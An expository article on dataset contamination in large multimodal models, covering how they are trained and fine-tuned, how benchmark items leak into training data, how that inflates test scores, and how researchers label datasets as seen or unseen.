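# Dataset contamination and the split between seen and unseen datasets in evaluating fine-tuned large multimodal models

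## How large multimodal models are trained, fine-tuned and tested

A large multimodal model is a language model joined to an image encoder. It takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers test such models on public datasets of images and questions. Most of these datasets include both training and test material, and much of that material is used to train the models. Dataset contamination occurs when training data contains benchmark material that could raise a test score for reasons other than the ability being tested. As a precaution, researchers often sort test datasets into "seen" ones, whose training material was used to train the model, and "unseen" ones, which have no known use in its training, and compare scores on the two. Judging that comparison requires knowing how the model was trained, because benchmark material can enter at several stages and each stage changes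 different parts of the model.

### From image to answer

Suppose a user submits a photograph of a street and asks what colour the bus is. The photograph goes first to the image encoder, a neural network that cuts it into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). In ZAYA1-VL-8B, a small model from the company Zyphra, the patches measure 14 by 14 pixels, so a photograph of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 patches (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026, *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*).

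Next, a set of layers called the connector turns the encoder's output into input for the language model. ZAYA1's connector is a two-layer network that pools each block of four neighbouring patches into one vector, which leaves 256 vectors for this photograph. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, has a simpler connector that multiplies each patch vector by one learned matrix. Both connectors produce vectors of the same length as those that represent tokens, the words and word pieces a language model works with. In the last step, the widely used Qwen2.5-VL puts the patch vectors into the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

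The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. Training raises the probability of the correct answer, which is a product over its tokens x₁, x₂ and so on:

p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × …

In instruction tuning, both LLaVA and ZAYA1 compute this objective only over the answer tokens, with the image and question as context. The objective doesn't force the model to use the image, so when the question is enough to predict the answer, training can succeed on the text alone.

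### The stages of training

In text pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) change. The image encoder is usually trained separately, often on images paired with captions.

Image-text pretraining joins the vision encoder to the language model through a connector. The connector starts out untrained, so developers commonly train it alone first, with the other parts frozen. Liu and colleagues did this for LLaVA with 595,000 image-caption pairs. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger run, which used about 67 billion tokens to train the connector alone and then about a trillion to train the whole model. The second phase included visual question answering data, so a recent model can be trained on question-answer pairs well before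 fine-tuning.

In instruction tuning, the model trains on questions and requests paired with suitable answers. According to *V-GIFT* (2026), some developers update the full model, while others, following LLaVA, update only the connector and the language model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists 665,000 training examples for LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, including 83,000 from VQAv2, 80,000 from OCR-VQA and 9,000 from OK-VQA. The model trained on more questions than these counts suggest, because the team merged all questions about one picture into a single example. Some developers then do further post-training. Qwen3-VL, for example, went through fine-tuning on long worked reasoning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning.

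The last, optional step is to fine-tune the finished multimodal model, called the base model, on data from a single benchmark or application. The original LLaVA paper has an early example, a separate version of the model that the team fine-tuned on science questions.

This order is traditional but no longer universal. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) calls it late fusion and reports that early fusion, which mixes in images from the start of pretraining, is becoming more common. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Llama 4 and Gemini as early-fusion models. Such models may have little or no text-only training stage.

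Researchers still use LLaVA-1.5, although it is far behind the current state of the art. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) uses it because it is one of a few models with public data and a fully reproducible training pipeline. This openness matters more than ability in work on contamination, because researchers can look up what the model was trained on.

### Full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

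Full fine-tuning can change every parameter of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) point out in *LoRA* that each fine-tuned copy is as large as the original, so a lab that adapts a 175-billion-parameter model to ten tasks has to store ten models of that size. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes most of the model and trains a small number of parameters, often newly added ones.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the best-known method of this kind. Take one weight matrix W in the language model, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction, so that the layer computes with

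W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and one chooses it much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. At the start B contains nothing but zeros, so the product BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before. (In practice a constant factor also scales the correction.) Once training is over, one can add BA to W and store the sum, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

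A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. Together, A and B have about 65,500 entries when r = 8, or 0.4% as many, and about a million when r = 128, or one sixteenth as many. Hu and colleagues used r = 4 on GPT-3 and adapted only some of its matrices, which shrank the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Other methods put the trainable parameters elsewhere. Adapters are small extra layers inside the network, prefix-tuning puts trainable vectors in front of the input, and IA3 learns factors that rescale the network's internal signals. Zhou, He and colleagues (2024) compared all three with LoRA in *An Empirical Study on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for MultiModal Large Language Models*. They applied each method only to the language model, kept the image encoder frozen, and tried the connector both frozen and fully trainable. "Parameter-efficient" may therefore describe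 only one part of a multimodal model.

Fine-tuning a model on one task can damage abilities it already had, which researchers call forgetting. There is some evidence that LoRA, which trains relatively few parameters, limits this damage. It forgot least in 9 of 12 settings when *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six parameter-efficient methods on language and image tasks. The evidence that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning is weaker. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning with a suitably low learning rate (the size of each training step) can beat LoRA at both learning the new task and keeping old abilities. It attributes an earlier finding in LoRA's favour to that study's use of only one learning rate per method. The number of trainable parameters is therefore not enough to predict how much a model will forget.

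### The recurring datasets

Ten datasets come up again and again in this literature.

| Dataset | Source of the images | Task | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | COCO photographs | Open-ended questions with short answers | VQA score |
| OK-VQA | COCO photographs | Questions that need outside knowledge | VQA score |
| OCR-VQA | Book covers | Questions about the text on the cover | Accuracy |
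| ScienceQA | School science materials | Multiple-choice science questions | Accuracy |
| VizWiz | Photographs taken by blind people | The photographers' own questions, some unanswerable | VQA score |
| IconQA | Abstract diagrams and icons | Choosing an answer or filling in a blank | Accuracy |
| Flickr30k | Everyday photographs from Flickr | Writing a caption | CIDEr |
| COCO captions | COCO photographs | Writing a caption | CIDEr |
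| MMMU | University exams, quizzes and textbooks | College-level questions, mostly multiple-choice | Accuracy |
| MMStar | Older benchmarks | Multiple-choice questions selected because they need the image | Accuracy |

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The VQA score allows for disagreement among people. Several annotators, typically ten, answer each question, and a model's answer earns full credit if at least three of them gave it and partial credit if fewer did. CIDEr measures how much a generated caption overlaps with human captions of the same picture in words and short phrases, giving more weight to less common phrases. It is not a percentage and can exceed 100.

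COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with captions and outlines of the objects in them, appears three times in the table. Training datasets with other names also draw on it. For the original LLaVA, Liu and colleagues had a text-only GPT model write 158,000 instruction examples (conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions) from the captions and object positions of COCO images. Because datasets listed separately in a results table can share images, a model may be trained on a photograph in one dataset and tested on it in another.

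### Splits and scores

The makers of a dataset usually divide it into a training split for fitting models and a test split for scoring them. They often add a validation split for choosing settings during development.

A test score is an average over particular questions, but people use it to estimate how the model would do on further questions of the same kind, gathered in the same way. With n questions and a true accuracy of p, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.3 percentage points for 1,340 questions and an accuracy near 61%. The formula covers only random sampling error, and it assumes that the test questions are new to the model. If the model has trained on them, the score still correctly describes its performance on those questions, but it no longer reliably estimates its performance on others.

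A reported test score may not come from a dataset's full test split. Some dataset makers keep the test answers private, so researchers use the validation split instead. Shapourian and colleagues report validation scores for VQAv2 and MMMU, and Zhou and colleagues do so for VizWiz. Researchers also commonly use samples of a dataset. For VQAv2 and OCR-VQA, Zhou and colleagues drew 20,000 training questions and 5,000 test questions from the much larger originals. Two papers that report scores on the same dataset may therefore have used different questions.

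### Seen, unseen and contaminated

A dataset is seen if its training split was used to train the base model, and unseen if it has no known use in that training. Zhou and colleagues studied several base models at once and applied a stricter definition. They counted a dataset as seen only if all of the models had trained on it (OK-VQA, OCR-VQA and VQAv2) and as unseen only if none had (ScienceQA, VizWiz, IconQA and Flickr30k). The label depends on the model as well as the dataset, so ScienceQA is unseen for LLaVA-1.5 but seen for the version of the original LLaVA that was trained on it.

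A "held-out" dataset is one that someone deliberately kept out of training to test on it. "Unseen" is a weaker term, since a dataset may be called unseen when it was left out by accident, or merely because the developer has not published a full list of training datasets.

Researchers use "contamination" in different ways. Zhou and colleagues use it for training data that includes information that belongs only in the test set. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, use it for a model's exposure to either the training data or the test data of a benchmark. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on the VQAv2 training split, which is contamination under the second definition but legitimate under the first. It helps to distinguish exposure to a benchmark's training data from exposure to its test data.

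Training-split exposure means that a model was trained on a dataset's training split but not on its test items. This is a legitimate use of the split, and developers often do it on purpose and disclose it. Liu and colleagues mark LLaVA-1.5's scores on such datasets with an asterisk. When they added the training split of GQA, a set of machine-generated questions about photographs, the model's GQA score rose from 51.4 to 62.0. Its scores on two broader benchmarks barely changed, going from 30.3 to 30.7 on MM-Vet and from 1,450 to 1,469 out of 2,000 on MME. Most of the GQA gain therefore looks specific to that dataset, and scoring higher than a model without GQA training would not by itself show that LLaVA-1.5 sees better.

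Test-item exposure means that the model trained on the test items themselves, in whole or in part. Song and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with ScienceQA questions deliberately mixed into the instruction data. On a sample of 1,340 test questions, the model scored 61.4% without any ScienceQA questions in its training data, 64.3% with 2,000 questions from the training split, and between 69.4% and 71.5% with the 1,340 test questions themselves, depending on where they were placed in the data. The 2.9-point rise from the training-split questions is not much larger than chance variation, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to about 1.9 points, though probably less here because both models answered the same questions. The rise of 8 to 10 points from the test questions is well beyond chance variation.

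## How test material enters training data and what it does to a score

Song and colleagues deliberately put test questions into LLaVA-1.5's training data. In ordinary training runs, test material usually gets in because benchmark makers and model developers draw on the same public sources. Often only part of a test item gets in, such as the question without its picture or the picture without its question, and some parts raise a score far more than others.

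### Unimodal and cross-modal contamination

Song and colleagues write a benchmark item as a triple (x, i, y), where x is the text input, i is the image and y is the correct answer. They distinguish two kinds of contamination by where the item turns up:

- In unimodal contamination, the text x or the pair (x, y) appears in the text-only data that trained the language model.
- In cross-modal contamination, the pair (x, i) or the whole triple (x, i, y) appears in the multimodal data, meaning the image-text pretraining data or the instruction data.

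Both definitions require the benchmark's own text, so an image that appears in training with a different caption or question fits neither. The same team still counts shared photographs as "potential overlap" when it reviews the training data of real models. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader view, in which a leak of either text or images can raise a multimodal score.

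### Five routes into the training data

Benchmark makers usually put their questions online, and language model developers collect as much web text as they can. A benchmark's questions and answers can therefore end up in a language model's pretraining data before the model is connected to an image encoder. This is unimodal contamination, and it can raise the model's score if the model has memorised which answer goes with which question, even though it never saw the pictures. Song and colleagues found that several language models used inside multimodal models could answer some picture-dependent questions without the picture. Unimodal contamination could explain this result, but so could lucky guesses and general knowledge.

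Test images can enter training data through web image-text pairs. Developers often train on images from the same sites that benchmark makers used, and Song and colleagues traced such links through the technical reports of eight open models. Idefics2 was trained on SBU Captions, whose images come from Flickr, as do COCO's. Phi-3-Vision was trained on a dataset that draws on Open Images, which is also the source of the images in the captioning benchmark NoCaps. A common source doesn't prove that any particular image is in both datasets. A web pair normally contains the text that appeared beside the image online, so it counts as cross-modal contamination only if that text is also the benchmark's. Some developers train on whole web pages with the images left in place, and these could include pages that display complete benchmark items.

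Instruction data can contain complete triples, which is the clearest case of cross-modal contamination. InternVL2's fine-tuning data includes ScienceQA, and Qwen-VL-Chat used COCO captions directly in pretraining. The developers may have used only the training splits, so this doesn't show that they trained on test items. But a training split can also contain test material. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) found that all the commonly used text benchmarks it examined contain near-duplicate questions, or questions whose context gives away the answer to another. If one such question is in the training split and the other is in the test split, training on the first exposes the second.

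Photographs shared between datasets are harder to notice because the dataset names differ. The multimodal model VILA, for example, trained on COCO photographs through VQAv2 and RefCOCO, and possibly through GQA, whose source collection also includes some COCO photographs. Each dataset has its own splits, so a test photograph in one can be a training photograph in another. Because the model trains on the image with a different question, this isn't cross-modal contamination by the strict definition.

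Finally, training data may contain paraphrased or synthetic copies of test items. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of text-only work, separates two cases. In exact contamination, the same item is in both the training data and the test data. In syntactic contamination, the training data contain a version of a test item with different punctuation, spacing, synonyms or sentence structure but the same meaning. Researchers disagree about whether the second case should count, because a model that answers a reworded question may be remembering or reasoning. Chen and colleagues count it. They also warn that the large amounts of synthetic training data written by language models may resemble the tasks in a benchmark. Song's definitions don't specify how close a copy must be. If reworded text counts as x, a paraphrase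 in a text corpus is unimodal contamination, and a paraphrase next to the original image is cross-modal.

There is good evidence that training on paraphrased test items can raise scores. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many paraphrased benchmark items in the public training data of Olmo 3, a text-only language model, even though the developers had worked hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on such paraphrases raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning about short stories, by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. Gains on the programming benchmark MBPP carried over to HumanEval, another programming benchmark, so some of that improvement may be a real gain in skill.

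### What an exposed share does to the score

Suppose a model trained on a share c of the test items. Let a be its accuracy on the clean items and b its accuracy on the exposed ones. The reported accuracy is then

A = (1 − c)a + cb

If 10% of test items are contaminated, and a model gets 60% of the clean items and 95% of the contaminated ones right, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5%, which is 3.5 points above its accuracy on clean items. A share of 10% is realistic, because Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, found about that share of their translation test examples in a mixture of public pretraining data.

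The reader of a results table sees only A. Even if the reader also knows c, two unknowns remain. Solving for a gives

a = (A − cb) / (1 − c)

Since b must lie between 0 and 100%, a score of 63.5% with c = 10% is compatible with any a from 59.4% (if b is 100%) to 70.6% (if b is 0). Values of a above 63.5% require the model to do worse on items it has trained on than on clean ones. If exposure never lowers accuracy, and the exposed items are no harder than the clean ones, then b is at least as large as a, so a is at most 63.5%.

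The range of possible values for a widens quickly as c grows. Without the assumption that exposure never hurts, it is about 1 point wide at c = 1%, but at c = 50% the same score of 63.5% is compatible with any a from 27% to 100%. If c is also unknown, as it often is to outsiders, a could in principle be zero, since a model that had memorised 63.5% of the items and failed the rest would get the same score.

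Even if a is known, it may differ from the score the model would have had without exposure, because the exposed items may be easier or harder than the rest. The inflation is c(b − b₀), where b₀ is the accuracy the same model would have had on the exposed items without training on them. If b₀ in the example were 90%, the inflation would be half a point, and most of the gap between a and b would exist because the exposed items were easier.

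*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that fine-tuning on a realistic number of paraphrased benchmark items also raised accuracy on other items of the same benchmark, which the model had not trained on. When this happens, the score on clean items is inflated too, so comparing it with the score on exposed items understates the effect of contamination.

The 95% value for b is also only an illustration. In Song's ScienceQA experiment, b was about 70% and b₀ about 61%. If only a tenth of the questions had been exposed, with the same effect on each, the score would have risen by about 0.9 points. That is less than the standard error for a test of 1,340 questions, but it could still reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

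### When exposure leaves a score unchanged

In the inflation formula, exposure does not change the score when b equals b₀. The simplest case is that the model would have answered the exposed items correctly anyway. Or the training material may have lacked the part needed to answer them.

In *Towards Artwork Explanation in Large-scale Vision Language Models*, Hayashi, Sakai and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing an image during fine-tuning improves a multimodal model's accuracy on new questions about it. They built a dataset from about 10,000 Wikipedia articles on artworks and asked models to explain a particular aspect of a work, such as its history. They fine-tuned Qwen-VL-Chat with LoRA on 18,613 instructions about 7,704 images. One test set used images from this training data but asked for passages of the articles missing from it. The other used images that were not in the fine-tuning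 data. They report no significant difference in accuracy between the two sets and conclude that seeing an image without the relevant knowledge does not improve accuracy.

The scores do not rule out a small effect. The table gives entity F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well the people, places and other relevant entities in the model's explanation match those in the reference text. Each gain is the difference between two scores.

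| Title given to the model? | Images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Seen | 19.8 | 23.5 | 3.7 |
| Yes | Unseen | 20.8 | 22.0 | 1.2 |
| No | Seen | 6.9 | 15.0 | 8.1 |
| No | Unseen | 8.4 | 14.7 | 6.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored slightly lower on the seen set, so that set was probably a little harder. Fine-tuning then raised the seen scores by 1.8 to 2.5 points more than the unseen ones. The difference may be chance, but similar final scores don't prove that exposure to the images had no effect. The exposure was also light, with one pass through the data and about 2.4 instructions per image. "Unseen" here means only that the images were absent from the fine-tuning data. The artworks all have Wikipedia articles, so the base model may already have been trained on some of the images.

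A text-only experiment supports the idea that partial exposure has little effect on scores. Kocyigit and colleagues trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and inserted translation test examples into the pretraining data. They scored the models' translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Inserting source sentences with their translations raised the larger model's scores by up to 30 points. Inserting only the source sentences, or only the translations, had small and inconsistent effects. To check whether the models had become better at translation in general, the team also tested them on the following year's test sets, which it had not inserted. The average gain from full pairs was up to 26 points larger on the contaminated sets than on the clean ones.

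A source sentence without its translation is loosely comparable to a photograph without its question and answer. When the team inserted source sentences and translations as separate texts, scores rose more than with the translations alone, though less than with full pairs. The separate parts of a multimodal item might have a similar combined effect if they entered training data from different sources, but this experiment had no images, so it didn't test that.

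Exposure may also fail to help because the model is too weak to use it. The same study inserted test examples in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, which it had excluded from the rest of the pretraining data. Scores stayed near zero even with 100 copies of each example. A multimodal model that can barely read diagrams might likewise gain little from a few leaked diagram questions.

### Repetition

How much a score rises depends heavily on how often the model trained on each test item. The controlled studies that vary the number of repetitions all use text-only models.

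Bordt and colleagues trained models from scratch and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice and similar benchmarks into the training data. They repeated each group of questions a different number of times and held out another 10,000 questions for comparison. The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as "Chinchilla-optimal".

| Model size (parameters) | Never in training | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
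|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

These are measured values of a and b. If a tenth of a test had appeared four times in the training data, the 774-million-parameter model would have scored 50.7% instead of 49.2%. With 144 copies, it would have scored 53.8%. Larger models also gained more from the same small number of copies, at least up to 774 million parameters. The translation study also found more inflation in the larger model, with an average 2.5 times as large for the 8-billion-parameter model as for the 1-billion-parameter one. Contamination can therefore distort comparisons between models even when they all trained on the same leaked items.

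When a test requires long answers, it takes many more copies of it in the training data to raise scores. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) inserted between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test split of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, into the pretraining data of models with up to 344 million parameters. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. One reason is that the model had to write out a whole solution. Slight memorisation can be enough to change which of four options a model picks, but a model that reproduces each token of a memorised solution with probability 0.99 will reproduce 200 tokens without an error only 13% of the time. Most multimodal benchmarks require only a letter or a few words, so in this respect they are closer to multiple-choice tests.

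The gains on MATH disappeared when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so these small models had memorised particular texts. The 22-point gain on MuSR is compatible with this result because the training data there contained paraphrases. Varied copies may help a model learn something that still applies when the wording changes.

A model can also learn from test material well before the effect shows in its accuracy. In almost all of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, a single copy of the test set in the training data pushed the loss on the reference solutions (a measure of how improbable they are under the model) below the lowest value the researchers estimated any amount of clean training could reach.

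### Forgetting

Further training on other data can erase the effect. Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, inserting the benchmark questions only between one and two times the optimal amount. After further training on about five times the optimal amount of clean data, the model did no better on the questions it had seen, even those repeated 144 times, than on those it had not. The clean data had to be new, because when the team repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, forgetting levelled off before the effect was gone.

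The results were similar in a larger model. Adding four copies of each question from four benchmarks to the training data of an intermediate version of OLMo-7B raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining pretraining, 87% of that gain had disappeared, though about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks.

Part of the explanation lies in weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, each step multiplies the existing weights by (1 − γλ). The direct contribution of an earlier update therefore shrinks by the factor

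w = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ)…(1 − γ_Tλ)

over the next T steps. With a constant γ of 0.0003 and a λ of 0.1, 100,000 steps reduce it to about 5%. In the experiments, forgetting went faster than this factor. On that basis Bordt and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. They call the estimate heuristic, since early data can also influence a model indirectly, by changing what it learns next.

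A model forgets less when copies are spread throughout training, which is probably how most accidental contamination occurs. In both this study and the translation study, evenly spread copies had the largest final effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) repeated the experiment with evenly spread copies in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. Four copies of a question added about 1 point, but 144 copies still added 19 points.

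The effect on a score also depends on when the copies appear in training. In one of the translation runs, 100 copies inserted early caused a spike of about 70 BLEU points, which shrank to about 40 over about 100,000 further steps. Copies inserted late caused a smaller spike but left a larger final effect. If multimodal models behave similarly, benchmark text from early in the language model's pretraining should raise scores less than complete triples in the instruction data, because much less training follows instruction tuning. Position within the instruction data may matter little, since LLaVA-1.5 scored no lower in Song's experiment when the test questions came early than when they came late.

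Studies conflict on how later fine-tuning affects a contaminated model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the MATH training split lowered test loss for models that had trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test split, but raised it for models that had trained on more. They suggest that fine-tuning taught the models to handle new problems but erased memorised solutions. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), also on text-only models, reports that later training can revive the effects of earlier contamination. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores only on the contaminated benchmark, and did so more in larger models, whereas a reinforcement learning method also improved scores on an uncontaminated one. The studies may disagree partly because the models in the MATH study were very small. Until someone runs such a test on multimodal models, a fine-tuned model's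 score on a seen dataset could reflect contamination that fine-tuning has revived, weakened or left unchanged.

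## How researchers label datasets as seen or unseen

A model's test score may reflect exposure to related data during training, so interpreting the score starts with finding out what the model trained on. If the developers have published a list of training datasets, anyone can label a test dataset as seen or unseen by checking whether it is on the list.

A comparison of several models needs one set of labels for all of them. If the models' training lists are D₁, D₂, …, D_k, the strict rule that Zhou and colleagues use (seen by all of the models or by none) becomes

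seen = D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ D_k

unseen = every test dataset outside D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ D_k

A dataset that only some of the models trained on is labeled neither seen nor unseen. Adding a model to the comparison can move datasets into this group but never out of it, so a study of many models has fewer datasets that qualify for either label.

Because the rule compares only names, it misses photographs that datasets share.

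### From shared images to withheld tasks

Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019), in *12-in-1*, ran into this problem when they trained a single model on twelve datasets at once. Their model was a small forerunner of today's large multimodal models. It answered questions, found the image that fits a caption, located objects from a description and judged whether statements about images were true. Before training it, they counted how many of each dataset's test images were also among the training or validation images of the other eleven. Some of the results:

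| Test images from | Dataset whose training or validation images include them | Share included |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (matching images and captions) | VQAv2 | 100% |
| COCO (matching images and captions) | GQA | 33% |
| RefCOCO (locating described objects) | VQAv2 | 100% |
| Visual7W (pointing to the answer) | Visual Genome questions | 100% |
| Flickr30k (matching images and captions) | SNLI-VE | 98% |
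| SNLI-VE (judging statements about images) | Flickr30k | 94% |
| VQAv2 | Any of the other eleven | 0% |

Often, one dataset's training images include another's test images, but not the reverse. For example, training on VQAv2 exposes a model to every COCO test image, but none of the other eleven datasets exposes it to VQAv2 test images.

Lu and colleagues worried that an annotation made for one task could reveal an answer in another. If a model learns in training that a certain region of a photograph shows a "blue striped ball", it has an unfair advantage when a test question about the same photograph asks for the ball's colour. They therefore deleted every dataset's test images from all the training and validation sets. They left the test sets unchanged so that scores remained comparable with earlier work. The cleaning removed about 11% of the training examples. The share of images removed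 averaged 13% per dataset, ranging from zero for NLVR², which shares no images with the other datasets, to 23% for RefCOCOg.

Every multi-task model in the main comparison used the cleaned data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shared images would have raised the scores. The cleaning also covered only the twelve datasets. The model got its image features from an object detector trained on Visual Genome, which includes 43% of the COCO test images, so some test images may still have influenced the model.

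Instruction tuning shifted attention from shared images to whole datasets and tasks, because developers wanted to know whether a model could follow instructions for which it had no training examples. *MultiInstruct* (Xu, Shen and Huang, late 2022) applied instruction tuning to images and text. A few months later, *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) gathered 26 public datasets in 11 task categories and divided them into 13 "held-in" and 13 "held-out" datasets. It trained its models on the training splits of the held-in datasets and tested them on the held-out ones without further training.

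The held-out datasets differ in how far they are from the training data. Five of them belong to task categories that the model did train on: NoCaps and Flickr30k (captions), VizWiz (general questions), ScienceQA (questions that need knowledge) and TextVQA (reading text in images). The other eight come from four categories that the team withheld completely:

- visual reasoning: GQA, VSR and IconQA
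- questions about videos: MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and iVQA
- questions within a conversation: Visual Dialog
- image classification: HatefulMemes

The paper's appendix describes 13 held-out datasets, which matches the stated count, but only eight of the 13 held-in ones. The other five probably come from counting some datasets more than once, because the team also turned question-answering datasets into question-writing tasks, and the instruction data it took from LLaVA has three parts.

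Dai and colleagues write that they chose the datasets so that no evaluation data appeared in the training data, even under another dataset's name. It is less certain that the eight datasets test new tasks, because that depends on how the tasks are categorized. GQA counts as a withheld task, but it consists of questions about photographs, like VQAv2, which the model trained on. Conversation and visual reasoning also count as withheld, although the LLaVA data in the training set includes 58,000 conversations and 77,000 reasoning examples. Video is the clearest case of a new task, because the model had never trained on video.

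One experiment in the paper supports having the split. The team compared instruction tuning with ordinary multi-task training, which uses the same data without instructions. Both methods did about equally well on the held-in datasets, so the difference between them showed only on the held-out ones. There, instruction tuning brought a large improvement, while multi-task training left the model about where it had started.

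LLaVA-1.5's developers later put asterisks on their held-in scores. The asterisks are less informative than a designed split, but they are easy to add and show which scores readers should treat differently.

### A worked example

Zhou and colleagues labelled their datasets afterwards, since other people had trained the models. They used four base models: LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, ShareGPT4V and Qwen-VL-Chat. ShareGPT4V is LLaVA-1.5 with further training on about 100,000 detailed captions, so its list of training datasets is nearly the same as LLaVA-1.5's, and in practice the strict rule compares only two independent lists. The table applies the rule to some of the datasets listed in the study's appendix and to the study's own test datasets.

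| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | Qwen-VL-Chat | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seen |
| OCR-VQA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seen |
| OK-VQA | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a caveat | Seen |
| GQA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seen, but not tested |
| A-OKVQA | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| TextCaps | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| TextVQA | No | No | Yes | Neither |
| ScienceQA | No | No | No | Unseen |
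| VizWiz | No | No | No | Unseen |
| IconQA | No | No | No | Unseen |
| Flickr30k | No | No | No | Unseen |

Two models that have both "seen" VQAv2 may have trained on different questions, because developers often filter a dataset or train on only a sample of it. To even this out, Zhou and colleagues trained every model on a mixture of OK-VQA, OCR-VQA and VQAv2 before the main experiments, using full fine-tuning with the image encoder frozen.

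In the appendix, Qwen-VL-Chat's pretraining list includes VQAv2 and OCR-VQA but not OK-VQA. OK-VQA appears only in the fine-tuning entry, which consists of exactly the three datasets in the mixture. That entry may record only the team's own extra training. If so, OK-VQA was new to Qwen-VL-Chat before the study and is labeled "seen" only because the team trained the model on it.

The mixture makes the seen label more reliable, since each model certainly trained on all three datasets, but the base models in the experiments then differ from the ones their developers released. The extra training on short-answer questions could improve or worsen a model's performance on the unseen datasets, so the results may not apply exactly to the released models.

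The labels describe only what the base model had trained on before the experiment. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the training split of each dataset, including the unseen ones, before testing it. A model tested on ScienceQA had therefore already trained on thousands of other ScienceQA questions. InstructBLIP, by contrast, had not trained on its held-out datasets before it was tested on them. An "unseen" score from one study is therefore not comparable with a "held-out" score from the other, even on the same dataset.

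The paper also swaps two labels in an appendix table of dataset details, which lists VQAv2 as unseen and VizWiz as seen. The main text labels VQAv2 as seen and VizWiz as unseen, which matches the training lists, since all of them include VQAv2 and none include VizWiz.

The unseen labels are reliable only if the lists are complete, but Qwen-VL-Chat's list includes "in-house data" with no further description. That data could include ScienceQA, VizWiz or any other public dataset, so for this model "unseen" means "not known to be seen". The lists also leave out the text used to train the underlying language models and the images used to train the image encoders, so this way of labelling can't detect unimodal contamination.

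Flickr30k may also share photographs with SBU Captions, which Qwen-VL-Chat trained on, because both datasets take their images from Flickr. Only an automatic search of the images could settle whether they overlap.

### Unseen datasets with familiar images

Some researchers call a test dataset unseen even though they know it shares an image source with their training data. In *LamRA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the multimodal model Qwen2-VL to retrieval, the task of picking out the image or text that best fits a query. They trained it on M-BEIR, a collection of ten retrieval datasets with about 1.1 million training examples, including some from COCO and some from FashionIQ, a set of fashion photographs. Of the ten test datasets they call unseen, five take their images from COCO (Urban-1K, CIRCO, GeneCIS, Visual Dialog and SugarCrepe) and a sixth from FashionIQ.

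The paper discloses this by marking the six datasets with an asterisk in its results. In a note, the team explains that it still counts them as unseen because their captions or query formats differ greatly from those in the original datasets. For example, Urban-1K has long captions written by GPT-4V, while COCO has short ones written by people. A CIRCO query pairs a picture with a description of how the wanted picture differs from it.

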